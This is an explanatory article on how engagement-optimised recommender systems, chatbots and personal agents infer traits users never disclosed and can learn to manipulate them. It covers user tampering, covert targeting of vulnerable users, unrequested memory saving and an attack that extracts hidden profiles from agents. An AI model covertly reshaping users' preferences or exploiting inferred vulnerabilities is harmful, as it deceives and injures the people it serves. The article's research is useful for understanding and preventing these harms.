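# Covert behavioural profiling and manipulation by adaptive systems: how they arise and how to prevent them

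## How adaptive systems learn from users, and when influence becomes manipulation

An adaptive system is software that changes what it shows or says to a user based on how that user and others have behaved. Video feeds are the most familiar example, and others include notification schedulers, many games and some chatbots. A recommender system is an adaptive system that selects and orders items, such as videos or posts, for each user. Adaptive systems mostly rely on a behavioural profile instead of asking people what they want. The profile is whatever the software has inferred about a person from their behaviour, stored as labels ("likes cycling") or as unlabelled numbers. Companies usually tune these systems to raise engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, watch time, replies or return visits.

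Critics have two main worries, both of which arise from ordinary engineering. The first is that a system's profile of a person may come to include things the person never disclosed. The second is that software tuned for engagement may change people or wear them down, even if nobody at the company planned it, because this raises engagement more than serving them does.

### One cycle of a video feed

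When someone opens a short-video app, it already has a log of which clips she finished on earlier visits, which she flicked past after a second, what she liked, and when she left. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, the company's public description of its short-video feed, explains how the feed selects what to show her. The software collects candidate videos from accounts she follows and from others like them, and a lightweight model cuts these to between roughly 10 and 100. Further models then predict how long she would watch each one and whether she would finish it, like it, hide it, or carry on to another afterwards. These predictions are based largely on her behaviour and other people's. For watch length, the inputs include what she has recently watched and how often other viewers stayed to the end.

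The software combines these predictions into a single score per video. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, describes the core of the usual formula as a weighted sum of predicted engagements, often with hundreds of extra terms. Suppose the models expect her to watch video A for 20 seconds, with a 1 per cent chance of a like, and video B for 8 seconds, with a 6 per cent chance. If a second counts for 1 point and a like for 100, A scores 21 and B scores 14, so A goes first. If a like counts for 400 points instead, B goes first by 32 to 24, even though nothing about the viewer or the videos has changed.

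She watches some clips and skips others, and the log grows. Engineers retrain the models on the new data, and the cycle repeats. The data record her reactions to videos that earlier versions of the models picked, so they are not a neutral sample of her tastes. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out that after a few rounds it is hard to tell whether the system has learned about its users, whether the users have changed on their own, or whether the system has taught them to behave in ways that suit its target.

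### Policy, reward and horizon

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. A busker follows a policy if she plays ballads in the rain and dance tunes on Fridays. The reward is the number that training tries to raise, such as the amount of money she collects. Reinforcement learning (RL) means training a policy by trial and feedback to obtain as much reward as possible. The busker does this if she varies what she plays for a month and keeps whatever earned the most.

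A myopic policy maximises the reward from the next response. A busker with such a policy picks each song for the coins that song will bring. A long-horizon policy maximises the total reward over many interactions. With one, she might play an unpaid request for a commuter who passes every day, or stop halfway through her best tune each evening so that people come back for the rest. Formally, a long-horizon policy maximises r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. When γ is zero, only the next response counts and the policy is myopic.

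Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, runs a policy of this sort on its app, described in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023). The policy observes a user's age, gender, location and recent behaviour. At every request, it sets eight weights, one for each kind of predicted response, and the six videos with the highest weighted sums go to the user's phone. RL trains the policy mainly to shorten the time between leaving the app and opening it again. The engineers set γ at 0.95 per session, so the gap after the twentieth session still counts about 38 per cent as much as the gap after the first. In a live trial on randomly split users, app openings settled 0.45 per cent higher than under an older method of searching for weights, and daily users 0.2 per cent higher. Both effects are small, and both measure users returning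 to the app.

A company can optimise for long-term engagement without reinforcement learning. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest does this in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. They found return visits unsuitable as a training signal because they were too sparse, too delayed and too hard to credit to any one recommendation, so they searched the logs for behaviour within a session that predicts a return. Saving items and exploring in depth predicted that users would return, while skimming across many topics predicted the opposite once the researchers controlled for how much each user had seen. Users also came back sooner after longer sessions. The median gap was about 2.2 hours shorter after sessions of more than five minutes than after shorter ones, though this correlation may not be causal. Pinterest now uses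 such early signs to rank content on its home feed, in search and in notifications.

A policy with a short horizon can still do harm. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences changed as they consumed content. The reinforcement learning (RL) policy drove those preferences towards one spot, and the myopic (short-horizon) policy did the same, less strongly.

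### Why companies optimise engagement, and what it misses

Engagement data is easy to collect and available immediately. *Beyond a Scalar* (2026), a paper on predicting watch time, reports that short-video platforms log watch time for nearly every video they show. Engagement is also tied to income. In its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) lists both user engagement levels and its reliance on advertising revenue among the risks to its business. Ranking by predicted engagement also increases the time people spend on a platform. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 that gave some users a feed in roughly chronological order. Over three months, those users spent on average 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram than users who had the full production ranking. That ranking includes much besides predicted engagement, so predicted engagement doesn't account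 for all of the difference.

People may not have benefited from the extra time. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what people choose, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Both can mislead, because choices depend on the available options and answers depend on how the question is worded. People also have preferences about their own preferences. Ashton and Franklin give the example of someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't.

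Company data show a gap between what users engage with and what they say they want. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asked users in the feed how well a video matched their interests. Judged by their answers, only 48.3 per cent of the videos that earlier rules of thumb had marked as true interests were correctly marked. A model trained on the survey reached 63.2 per cent. When Meta added that model to the ranking, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and total engagement by 5.2 per cent. Stated preferences and engagement therefore need not conflict, and a company can gain by asking users what they want. But the two can conflict. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote, in a passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote, that people engage more with content near the limit of what the rules allow "even when they tell us afterwards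 they don't like the content."

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that the trouble would remain even if a platform's owners wanted only to make users happy. Their example is a party host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest who emptied it was hoping he would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been the right choice if it had held salad. Their mathematical model splits a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − q after each item. Consuming an item also means giving up something else worth W. After each item, the impulsive self continues to the next with probability p, whether or not the reflective self has had enough. On average, a user consumes 1/(1 − q) items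 worth having, followed by p/(1 − p) items that give no value and still take the place of something worth W.

In a made-up example, q is 0.9, v is 1.5 and W is 1. With no impulsive self, a session runs to 10 items and leaves the user 5 units better off. If p is 0.8, the session grows to 14 items and the gain shrinks to 1. If p is 0.9, the session would run to 19 items and the user would lose 4, so a user who foresees this stays away altogether. Someone tracking only session length would think the feed was steadily improving until the user deleted their account. This is theory, and only data on real feeds can show how often they behave this way, but it explains how good intentions and accurate data could still produce a bad feed.

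There is evidence that short-run engagement can be a poor guide even to long-run engagement. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was 0.5 per cent lower after three weeks but had passed that of the comparison group by three months. Neither result measures benefit to the viewer. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of how much viewing Netflix's recommendations add, makes no precise claim about consumer welfare because the same choices are compatible with different explanations of why people made them.

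### Four dimensions of manipulation

A feed that misjudges what people want serves them poorly, but that alone does not make it manipulative. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts often define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, but they disagree about how to separate it from legitimate influence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, break the disagreement into four dimensions: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

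A system has an incentive to behave in a certain way when doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. An analyst can find such incentives by drawing a causal diagram. In a video feed, for example, the system's choice of video affects the viewer's state, and her state affects later reward. If a path in the diagram runs from the choice to the reward through her state, the system has an incentive to influence that state. Researchers call this user tampering when the path runs through her opinions or preferences. The incentive depends on how far ahead training counts reward, because addicting a viewer takes more than one video. A system may also fail to act on an incentive because it has too little data or training.

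Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. They use this definition to separate reliable patterns from flukes. They make no claim about minds, and they hold that designers remain responsible whether or not a system has intent.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. On this account, a person who knows about the influence is persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they do not.

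Judging whether a system has harmed someone requires comparing their outcome with what would otherwise have happened, but the right baseline is not obvious. It could be a random feed, a competitor's feed or no feed at all. People also change for reasons unrelated to software, and many of those changes are welcome.

Carroll and colleagues do not settle on one definition. Requiring all four dimensions at once gives a strict one, which three cases can test.

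Engineers might use reinforcement learning to train an app that recommends a student's next mathematics exercise, with rewards based on her results. The app then has an incentive to change her beliefs and, if it works, does so reliably. The student cannot say why one exercise follows another, so the influence is slightly covert, but she knows its aim, agrees to it and benefits. Some researchers have proposed counting all intentional influence as manipulative, and this case is a good reason not to.

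An openly labelled advertisement for running shoes is not manipulative either, at least in its plain form, because the viewer knows that the advertiser has an incentive and intends to influence her. Personalisation makes the case less clear. If software chose the hour and the image because her log suggests that she buys on impulse when tired, she can see from the label that someone wants her money, but not that the advertisement relies on this targeting to work.

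Suppose a feed's logs show that one viewer stays longer after eleven at night when the videos are about distressing subjects such as accidents, illnesses and missing children. The system predicts longer watch times for such videos at that hour and ranks them higher. She watches for an hour and sleeps badly. The system plainly has an incentive to show her these videos, since its target is longer watching. She can see each video but not the pattern, so the influence is largely covert. Harm looks likely, but it depends on the viewer, since a nurse who studies emergency medicine after a late shift might leave the same log and be glad of the videos. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on a service next month, or whether they approve of a change once it has happened. These stated preferences can help when behaviour alone doesn't show whether the videos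 are harmful. Intent is the hardest dimension to settle in this case.

### Hidden from whom, and intended by whom

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as hidden influence, the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power. Influence can be covert in the sense that the person affected does not know about it, even if nobody deliberately hid it. The engineers behind the night-time feed may never have looked at what the models do with the hour of the day, and may be as surprised as the viewer. She still does not know the pattern, so she has no chance to resist it or agree to it. It is unclear whether she must be unaware of the outcome, the psychological mechanism, the training process, or the fact that software is choosing at all. Asking her is an unreliable test, because people misjudge how such systems work and may report being influenced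 simply because they were asked.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, doubts that hiddenness is the right test for manipulation. A subscription that is easy to start and exhausting to cancel manipulates customers who know what is going on. This case does not fit well into Carroll and colleagues' scheme, which would call it coercion because the customer is aware and does not assent, even though she can still cancel if she persists. Klenk also objects on practical grounds that if manipulation has to be hidden, exposing it ends it, and the job of spotting it falls on the people it targets. A notice reading "we show you upsetting videos at night because you watch them" would make a video feed less covert but not much better.

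A more basic objection to requiring intent is that an optimiser adjusts numbers to raise a score, and it is far from clear that any part of it intends to affect anyone. The formal definitions that Carroll and colleagues review mostly depend on what the system foresees or how it values the alternatives, and many trained models have no readable record of either. But a definition without intent seems too broad. A system that tries actions at random while learning may once do something covert and harmful that happens to raise its score, and this would count as manipulation.

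*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes a way to attribute intent to a system based on its designers' intent, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects, though this gets harder the more autonomously the system acts. Legal definitions vary in whether they require intent. Klenk replaces intent with indifference, so that influence is manipulative when it aims at an effect and the means were not chosen in order to show people reasons. This covers a website owner who lets automated tests install whichever design sells most and so ends up with a dark pattern, an interface that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* expresses the same idea in terms of function, in that a design can serve a purpose that no individual or group intended. The indifference test would count almost any feed ranked purely for attention as manipulative,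 even one of harmless cat videos, so it needs to be combined with a separate judgement of harm.

One behavioural test of intent, which Carroll and colleagues also discuss, is whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. If distressing clips stopped keeping this viewer up late, they would sink in the ranking after the next retraining. Even a simple predictor of watch time therefore passes the test without containing anything like a plan, because the whole loop of logging, retraining and tuning makes the adjustment. Carroll and colleagues warn that this outer loop may push short-term systems towards long-term manipulative strategies if those raise profits. People run the loop, see the experiment results and decide which version to launch, so for a feed of this kind a company's experiment records probably hold better evidence of intent than the model does.

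## How systems infer traits that users never disclosed

The viewer who stayed up late watching distressing videos never told the app that she was anxious or slept badly. The app had only her log, but a system can infer a good deal about mood, health or judgement from logs like hers, even if no engineer defined those things as categories.

### From a log to a user vector

Apps can record how long someone pauses on a video, whether they replay it, when they watch it, how fast they type and what they buy. These records are too many and too varied to compare directly, so recommender systems commonly compress them into a user vector, a list of numbers that summarises how a person tends to respond.

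In the simplest design, every user and every video has a vector of the same length. To predict a response, the software multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. Training starts with random numbers and adjusts both sets of vectors to shrink the gap between predicted and recorded responses. With two entries per vector, for example, training might give a viewer (1.0, 0.2), a video about a motorway crash (0.9, 0.1) and a dance clip (0.1, 0.8). The predicted responses are then 0.92 for the crash video and 0.26 for the dance clip. Nobody decided what the first entry would stand for. It is high for this viewer because she watched the same videos as other people whose first entry is high.

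More recent designs process whole sequences of events. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that compresses 50 vectors, each representing an event in a user's history, into 16, and another that reduces the entire history to a single vector.

*Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations* (Resheff, Elazar and colleagues, 2018) showed that someone who holds such vectors from a common type of recommender, plus some outside data, can recover users' gender and age. For example, an analyst who knew the ages of a few thousand users could train a small model to predict age from the vector, then run it on everyone else. According to *Learning Fair Representations for Recommendation* (2021), this leak occurs even when the behaviour data contain nothing sensitive, because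 behaviour correlates with sensitive traits.

Leaving out the labels therefore doesn't remove the information, and it may not make a company's predictions much worse. *Gender In Gender Out* (2022) found that giving a recommender its users' gender, age, occupation and location did not always improve its predictions.

These papers dealt with demographic facts. The same argument extends to mood, health and gullibility, because a trait can end up in the vector if it changes behaviour in a way that helps to predict responses. Insomnia changes when people open an app. Low mood may change what they linger on, though a vector built from months of data would capture habitual low mood better than one bad evening. If some users reliably click on advertisements for miracle cures, training will move their vectors closer together, and the position they share then works as a measure of gullibility, even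 if nobody labels it as one.

Some systems describe the traits they infer in words. *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"* (2026) describes software in use at a bank, in which a language model interprets patterns of purchases rather than individual customers, so the cost doesn't grow with the number of customers. The paper acknowledges that inferring attributes from purchases has much in common with a privacy attack on the same records. It evaluates the descriptions only qualitatively, so their error rate is unknown.

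### How weak signals add up

Several weak signals, such as a late-night purchase, can together be strong evidence of a trait, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 per cent of an app's users are vulnerable to high-pressure selling. Three signals are each six times as common among them as among other users: buying after midnight, reopening the same offer several times, and finishing videos about quick money. Suppose too that the signals occur independently within each group.

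Before any signal appears, the odds that a given user is vulnerable are 2 to 98. Each signal multiplies the first number by six.

| Signals seen | Odds | Probability that the user is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 : 98 | 2% |
| One | 12 : 98 | 11% |
| Two | 72 : 98 | 42% |
| Three | 432 : 98 | 82% |

If 2,000 of the app's 100,000 users are vulnerable, and each of the three signals appears independently in 60 per cent of them and 10 per cent of the rest, then about 432 vulnerable users and 98 others will show all three. Almost one in five of the people who fit the pattern are not vulnerable, and 1,568 vulnerable users do not fit it.

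The figure of 82 per cent depends heavily on the three signals being independent. People who work night shifts might buy after midnight, reopen offers during breaks and watch whatever is on, all because of their shifts. In the extreme case, where anyone who shows one signal shows all three, the second and third add nothing and the true probability stays at 11 per cent. Software that treated the signals as independent would still report 82 per cent, and 9,800 of the 11,000 people it flagged would not be vulnerable. With partial overlap, the probability lies in between. For example, it reaches about 33 per cent if, among users who already show the earlier signals, each additional one is only twice as common in vulnerable people as in others. Correlation can also strengthen the evidence, if the signals almost never coincide except in vulnerable people. A model trained on combinations of signals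 can learn these patterns, but it needs enough examples of each combination.

### Inference from ordinary text

Text reveals more about people than clicks do, and language models can infer attributes from it without special training for each one. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave the first thorough demonstration in *Beyond Memorization*. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles, labelled eight attributes by hand, and asked nine language models to infer the same attributes from the comments alone. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

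GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5 per cent of the labels, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.2 per cent. It did best on sex (97.8 per cent) and place of birth (92.7), and worst on education (67.8) and income (62.5). The researchers estimate that using the model cost about a hundredth as much as using human labellers and took about a 240th of the time.

Staab and colleagues drew the comments from forums likely to reveal personal attributes, and their labels came from people who read the profiles, not from the users. The 85.5 per cent figure therefore measures agreement with careful human readers in cases where those readers felt fairly sure. Accuracy on an average person's writing could be much lower.

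Removing names and places gave only limited protection. After a commercial tool removed the locations, dates, ages and similar details it detected, GPT-4's accuracy in identifying location fell from 86 to about 55 per cent. The tool worked best on comments that stated an attribute outright. In the hardest cases, where the clues were in slang or context, accuracy fell only from 69.2 to 61.5 per cent.

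Later work has made this kind of profiling easier to trace and to automate. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced a profiler that combines indirect cues from many ordinary posts and cites the posts behind each inference. Deleting the cited posts reduced accuracy much more than deleting the same number at random, which suggests that a few posts reveal most of the information. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) tested models that look up X accounts themselves. Accuracy varied widely between models and attributes, but the models never refused. They even guessed about suspended accounts, where they could see only a name and a picture.

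### Memory and personal agents

A chatbot with memory can carry information about a user from one conversation to the next. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) obtained the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had requested their own data under European law. The histories contained 2,050 saved memories, and the researchers found no explicit request to save 96 per cent of them. About half of the memories recorded something psychological, most often a desire or goal. One example in the paper notes that a user has been feeling lonely. For 35 per cent of participants, ChatGPT had stored information about health, although OpenAI's stated policy was not to save sensitive information unless the user asked.

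Most of these memories were faithful to the users' histories. A language model that checked them against each user's history rated 77 per cent as stated or paraphrased by the user, 14 per cent as logical inferences, and 9 per cent as weakly supported or unsupported. One person had asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. The true error rate may be lower than 9 per cent, because some entries came from uploaded files that the checking model didn't have.

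Models invent far more details about people when a task calls for them. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional people and asked for personalised writing, such as a dating profile or a description of the person's flat. Between 35 and 49 per cent of each model's claims went beyond the evidence. On average, 31 per cent of claims had no basis and 10.5 per cent relied on stereotypes. The rate was lowest, at 27 per cent, for choosing a gift and highest, at 59 per cent, for describing the flat, which is hard to do without inventing details. Some of the unsupported claims may happen to be true.

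Unsupported claims matter more if the system stores them. In a trial over eight rounds of conversation, nine of the 12 models added inferred attributes at a steady rate, typically five to 15 per round, and the models that added them fastest almost never removed any. The trial used only two fictional people, and its instructions told the models to keep earlier attributes, so it shows that errors can accumulate but doesn't measure how often they do in commercial products. ChatGPT users can correct or delete outdated memories, and Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that OpenAI was adding a feature that shows some of the memories and past chats behind an answer.

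Personal agents can have access to more personal information than chatbots because they can work inside a person's accounts. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, described in its *Introducing dots* as always-on agents. Each has its own computer and works across the apps its user chooses to connect, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). On 2 December the company opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). An agent with access to someone's email and calendar could see hospital appointments, debts and quarrels that the person never typed into a chat. This access helps agents do the work people give them, and it isn't evidence that OpenAI profiles anyone's health or weaknesses.

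*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) tested what language models could infer about people from their phones. Its 465 participants installed an app that read their contacts, calendar, current location and ten photos, and freely available models then produced five inferences about each person. Participants rated 48.8 per cent of the inferences accurate, 16.7 per cent somewhat accurate, and 30.9 per cent somewhat or extremely inaccurate. About one inference in 12 concerned a medical condition. One named an attention disorder and the drug the participant took for it, and the participant confirmed the inference.

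The researchers compared these results with an earlier finding that large data brokers were right 24.4 per cent of the time about people's gender and age bracket. The two figures are not really comparable, because the phone models could choose what to guess and some of their guesses were vague enough to fit many people, such as a suburban homeowner on a moderate to high income. Nearly a quarter used wording such as "you or someone close to you". Some guesses were wrong because the fact was about a friend or relative. In other cases the reasoning was little more than a stereotype, as when a model inferred a person's politics from how the neighbourhood votes. Even so, the study used only ten photos and about three minutes of computing per person, and a large company could use far more of both.

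### Recovering a hidden profile from a system's choices

A company can keep its profiles secret and still expose them, because they shape what users see. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Ads Become Profiles*, using 435,314 Facebook advertisements shown to 891 Australian volunteers between 2021 and 2023 and recorded by a browser extension. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, described each advertisement, summarised what each browsing session suggested about the user, and combined each user's summaries into a single profile. It had no access to the users' posts or clicks. The researchers compared its guesses with the volunteers' questionnaire answers.

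The table shows the share of users for whom the model guessed correctly. The "random census guess" picks answers at random in proportion to their frequency in the Australian population. The last column, calculated from the make-up of the sample, shows how often someone would be right if they always guessed the most common answer among these volunteers.

| Attribute | Model | Random census guess | Commonest answer in the sample |
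|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 75% | 50% | 64% |
| Age (seven brackets) | 41% | 15% | 21% |
| Income (12 brackets) | 9% | 8% | 16% |
| Education | 45% | 27% | 42% |
| Employment | 62% | 47% | 57% |
| Party preference | 40% | 20% | 37% |

The model predicted age well, with guesses that were on average less than one bracket from the truth. For income, its exact guesses were close to chance. Its guesses of party preference were much more accurate than the census guess, but the sample was far from representative of the country, as 37 per cent of the volunteers favoured Labor and only 3 per cent the Liberal–National Coalition. An attacker wouldn't know that in advance, so the census is still a reasonable baseline for a real attack. But the last column suggests that the advertisements themselves revealed rather little about politics or education.

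The researchers also asked six people to judge 100 single sessions. The judges averaged 74 per cent on gender, against 60 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 76 per cent for the later GPT-5. On education and employment, the models did better than the people. An ordinary browser extension, such as a coupon finder, already has permission to read the page and could collect the same material unnoticed.

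Li and colleagues applied a similar idea to personal agents in September 2026. In their scenario, the attacker is someone the agent deals with on the user's behalf, such as a supplier, who can't see the agent's memory and may make only ordinary requests. Suppose the agent, asked to suggest a restaurant, proposes only vegetarian places although nobody mentioned diet. The attacker's software forms the hypothesis that the user is vegetarian. It repeats the request to see whether the agent makes the same choice, then asks for something different, such as catering for a meeting. It accepts the hypothesis if the agent's choices keep fitting it and none contradicts it.

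The researchers ran nearly 49,000 tests across four benchmarks and three memory systems, with up to 16 follow-up requests in each test. They scored the results from 0 to 1, rewarding both finding facts in the hidden profile and avoiding false ones. Their method scored 0.619, and the best of seven existing attacks scored 0.100. Much of the difference came from choosing each question in light of earlier answers. On a subset where the full method scored 0.651, a fixed list of about as many questions scored only 0.281. Only about 63 per cent of the method's claims on that subset matched the hidden profile, although the word-matching rule may have rejected some correct paraphrases.

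The attack also worked on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, where it scored 0.50 on average with at most three requests, against 0.18 for the next best method. These tests used invented users and only 20 facts per service, all of which the researchers had already confirmed were stored. They therefore measure how readily stored facts leak, and don't show how much an outsider could learn about a real person. The most effective of three defences cut the attack's average benchmark score to 0.187 but made the agents worse at personalised tasks. This conflict is hard to avoid because a choice that suits a vegetarian also reveals that she is one.

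### Accuracy and use

A system can infer a trait accurately without using it against the person. A system that detects low mood could offer a helpline, do nothing, or show an advertisement for online betting. Some people would object to the inference itself, whatever the system did with it. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), a study of how people react to inferences from their own chats, notes that separate disclosures can combine to reveal things users did not expect.

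A wrong profile can also do harm. *PersonaFingerprint* (2026) tested whether software could recognise types of web user from behaviour such as scrolling rhythm and reliance on search, with language models doing the browsing. The software could wrongly assign an unfamiliar style to one of the types it knew. According to the paper, even a wrong label can be useful to a profiler, because the unfamiliar user often resembles the type in some respects. The user may then get treatment meant for someone else.

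Accuracy also depends on how many answers are possible. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), a study of agents with long-term memory, warns against comparing accuracy across its 24 attributes, because some have two possible values and others have more than 200.

How accurate a profile has to be before someone acts on it depends mostly on how much they lose by being wrong. In the earlier example, suppose a high-pressure offer earns the company £10 from a vulnerable user and loses it 50p by annoying anyone else. Showing the offer is profitable once the probability of vulnerability passes about 5 per cent, so a single signal, at 11 per cent, is enough, even though the resulting profile is wrong about eight people in nine. A system trained on revenue could arrive at the same policy without estimating vulnerability at all, by learning which vectors go with sales. Language models trained on user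 approval can similarly learn to single out susceptible users, as described in the section on chatbots.

Chen and colleagues found that gambling advertisements reached socially and economically vulnerable Facebook users more often than others. They could not tell how much of this difference came from the advertisers' choices, Facebook's delivery system or the users' own habits, and they did not measure the advertisements' effects on users.

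## Why maximising long-term engagement can reward changing the user

A behavioural profile predicts how a person will respond to the next item. But the items she sees over several weeks can change how she responds. If training rewards a system for her total engagement over those weeks, the system can earn more reward by turning her into someone who clicks more, even if no engineer planned it.

### Recommendation as a decision process

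Researchers who apply reinforcement learning (RL) to recommendation usually treat it as a Markov decision process. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, set out its five parts for news and social media:

- The **state** is what the system has on record about the user, such as how many items of each kind it has recently shown her and how many she clicked.
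- The **action** is the item, or set of items, that the system shows next.
- The **transition function** gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action.
- The **reward** is a number that usually depends on clicks, likes or other engagement.
- The **discount factor** is the γ introduced earlier.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. This assumption is doubtful for real users, because the record leaves out most of what goes on in their heads. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe Alice and Bob, two students who have just joined a platform. Both have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, so the system's records of them are identical. Alice clicked because politics interests her, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. If the next article is about federal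 politics, Alice is more likely than Bob to click on it.

To account for the difference, Kasirzadeh and Evans add a variable, θ, for the opinions and interests that the record does not capture. A user's θ affects what she clicks, and the recommendations she sees can affect her θ, because reading sometimes changes people's interests. A recommendation can therefore raise reward either by suiting the user as she is or by changing her so that later recommendations earn more reward.

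### A ten-step example

Suppose a feed shows a user ten items, one at a time, each either calm or outrageous. She clicks on calm items with probability 0.5, and seeing them doesn't change her. She clicks on outrageous items with probability 0.4 at first, but each one she sees raises that probability by 0.1, up to 0.8. Her click probability for outrageous items corresponds to θ. Each click earns one point of reward, and for now γ is 1, so later clicks count as much as earlier ones.

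| Item | Chance of a click on outrage | Total expected clicks, always outrage | Total expected clicks, always calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 7.0 | 5.0 |

The two feeds have the same expected total clicks after three items. The outrage feed leads from the fourth item and ends with 7.0 expected clicks, against 5.0 for the calm feed. A myopic policy starts with a calm item because it gets 0.5 expected clicks, against 0.4 for an outrage item. Calm items don't change the user, so the policy faces the same choice every time and never shows outrage. A long-horizon policy accepts fewer clicks at the start to get more later. Showing five items of each kind would get only 5.5 expected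 clicks, in any order. Discounting future clicks reduces the advantage of outrage, but over ten items, always showing outrage still beats always showing calm items as long as the discount factor γ is above about 0.52.

The click totals don't measure whether the user is better off. Ten outrage items are worth 4.0 clicks by the tastes she started with, and ten calm ones are worth 5.0. The outrage feed is worth 8.0 by the tastes she ends up with. The reward counts clicks under whatever tastes she has at the time, so it neither penalises nor rewards the change in her tastes itself.

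Such a system can learn to change people without anyone programming it to. If the logs cover enough users, training will pick up that people who have recently seen several outrage items click more often on the next one. A policy trained to maximise total clicks can use that pattern even if nobody has looked at it.

### Users who become easier to predict

The same problem arises for systems that only make predictions. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender judged on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can score higher by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. The paper uses "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in an algorithm's incoming data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. Sometimes the mix of users changes, as when inflammatory articles attract people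 with extreme views and put moderates off. Sometimes individual users change, as when exposure to a false story makes it seem more believable later. The shift can also be desirable. For example, a collision alarm is meant to prevent the crashes it predicts, which changes its own data.

An incentive can exist without affecting what a system learns. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the training method would not lead the system to the rewarded behaviour even with unlimited data, and revealed if it would. The system pursues the incentive if it shows that behaviour after training. In the ten-item example, the incentive to show outrage is hidden for a myopic policy and revealed for a long-horizon one.

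Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site to show that a change that looks purely technical can reveal a hidden incentive. The site had several types of user. A small neural network predicted which type of article each visitor would click on, and used that prediction to choose the article at the top of the page. Seeing an article always increased that type of user's interest in its topic. How often users visited also depended on how much the top article interested them. The network learned only from its current predictions, so its training did not directly reward it for improving future ones.

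The researchers then ran each of 20 trials with and without an extra layer of training. This layer ran 20 copies of the network side by side and, every ten steps, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. It ranked them on the same measure, accuracy. With the extra layer, accuracy rose sooner, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in networks more than 60 per cent accurate. Below that level, the extra layer was associated with less drift, which suggests that a system has to be fairly capable before it can benefit from changing its users.

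### A simulated feed of political news

Kasirzadeh and Evans studied RL more directly. In their causal diagram of the decision process, user tampering follows a path from a recommendation through the user's opinions to later reward. They call user tampering *learnable* if influencing those opinions would raise expected reward.

Learnable tampering may never happen, so the paper separately defines *exploiting* it. A policy exploits user tampering if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations cannot affect opinions. In the ten-item example, removing that effect would leave the click rate for outrage at 0.4 and training would settle on calm items, so the always-outrage policy exploits tampering.

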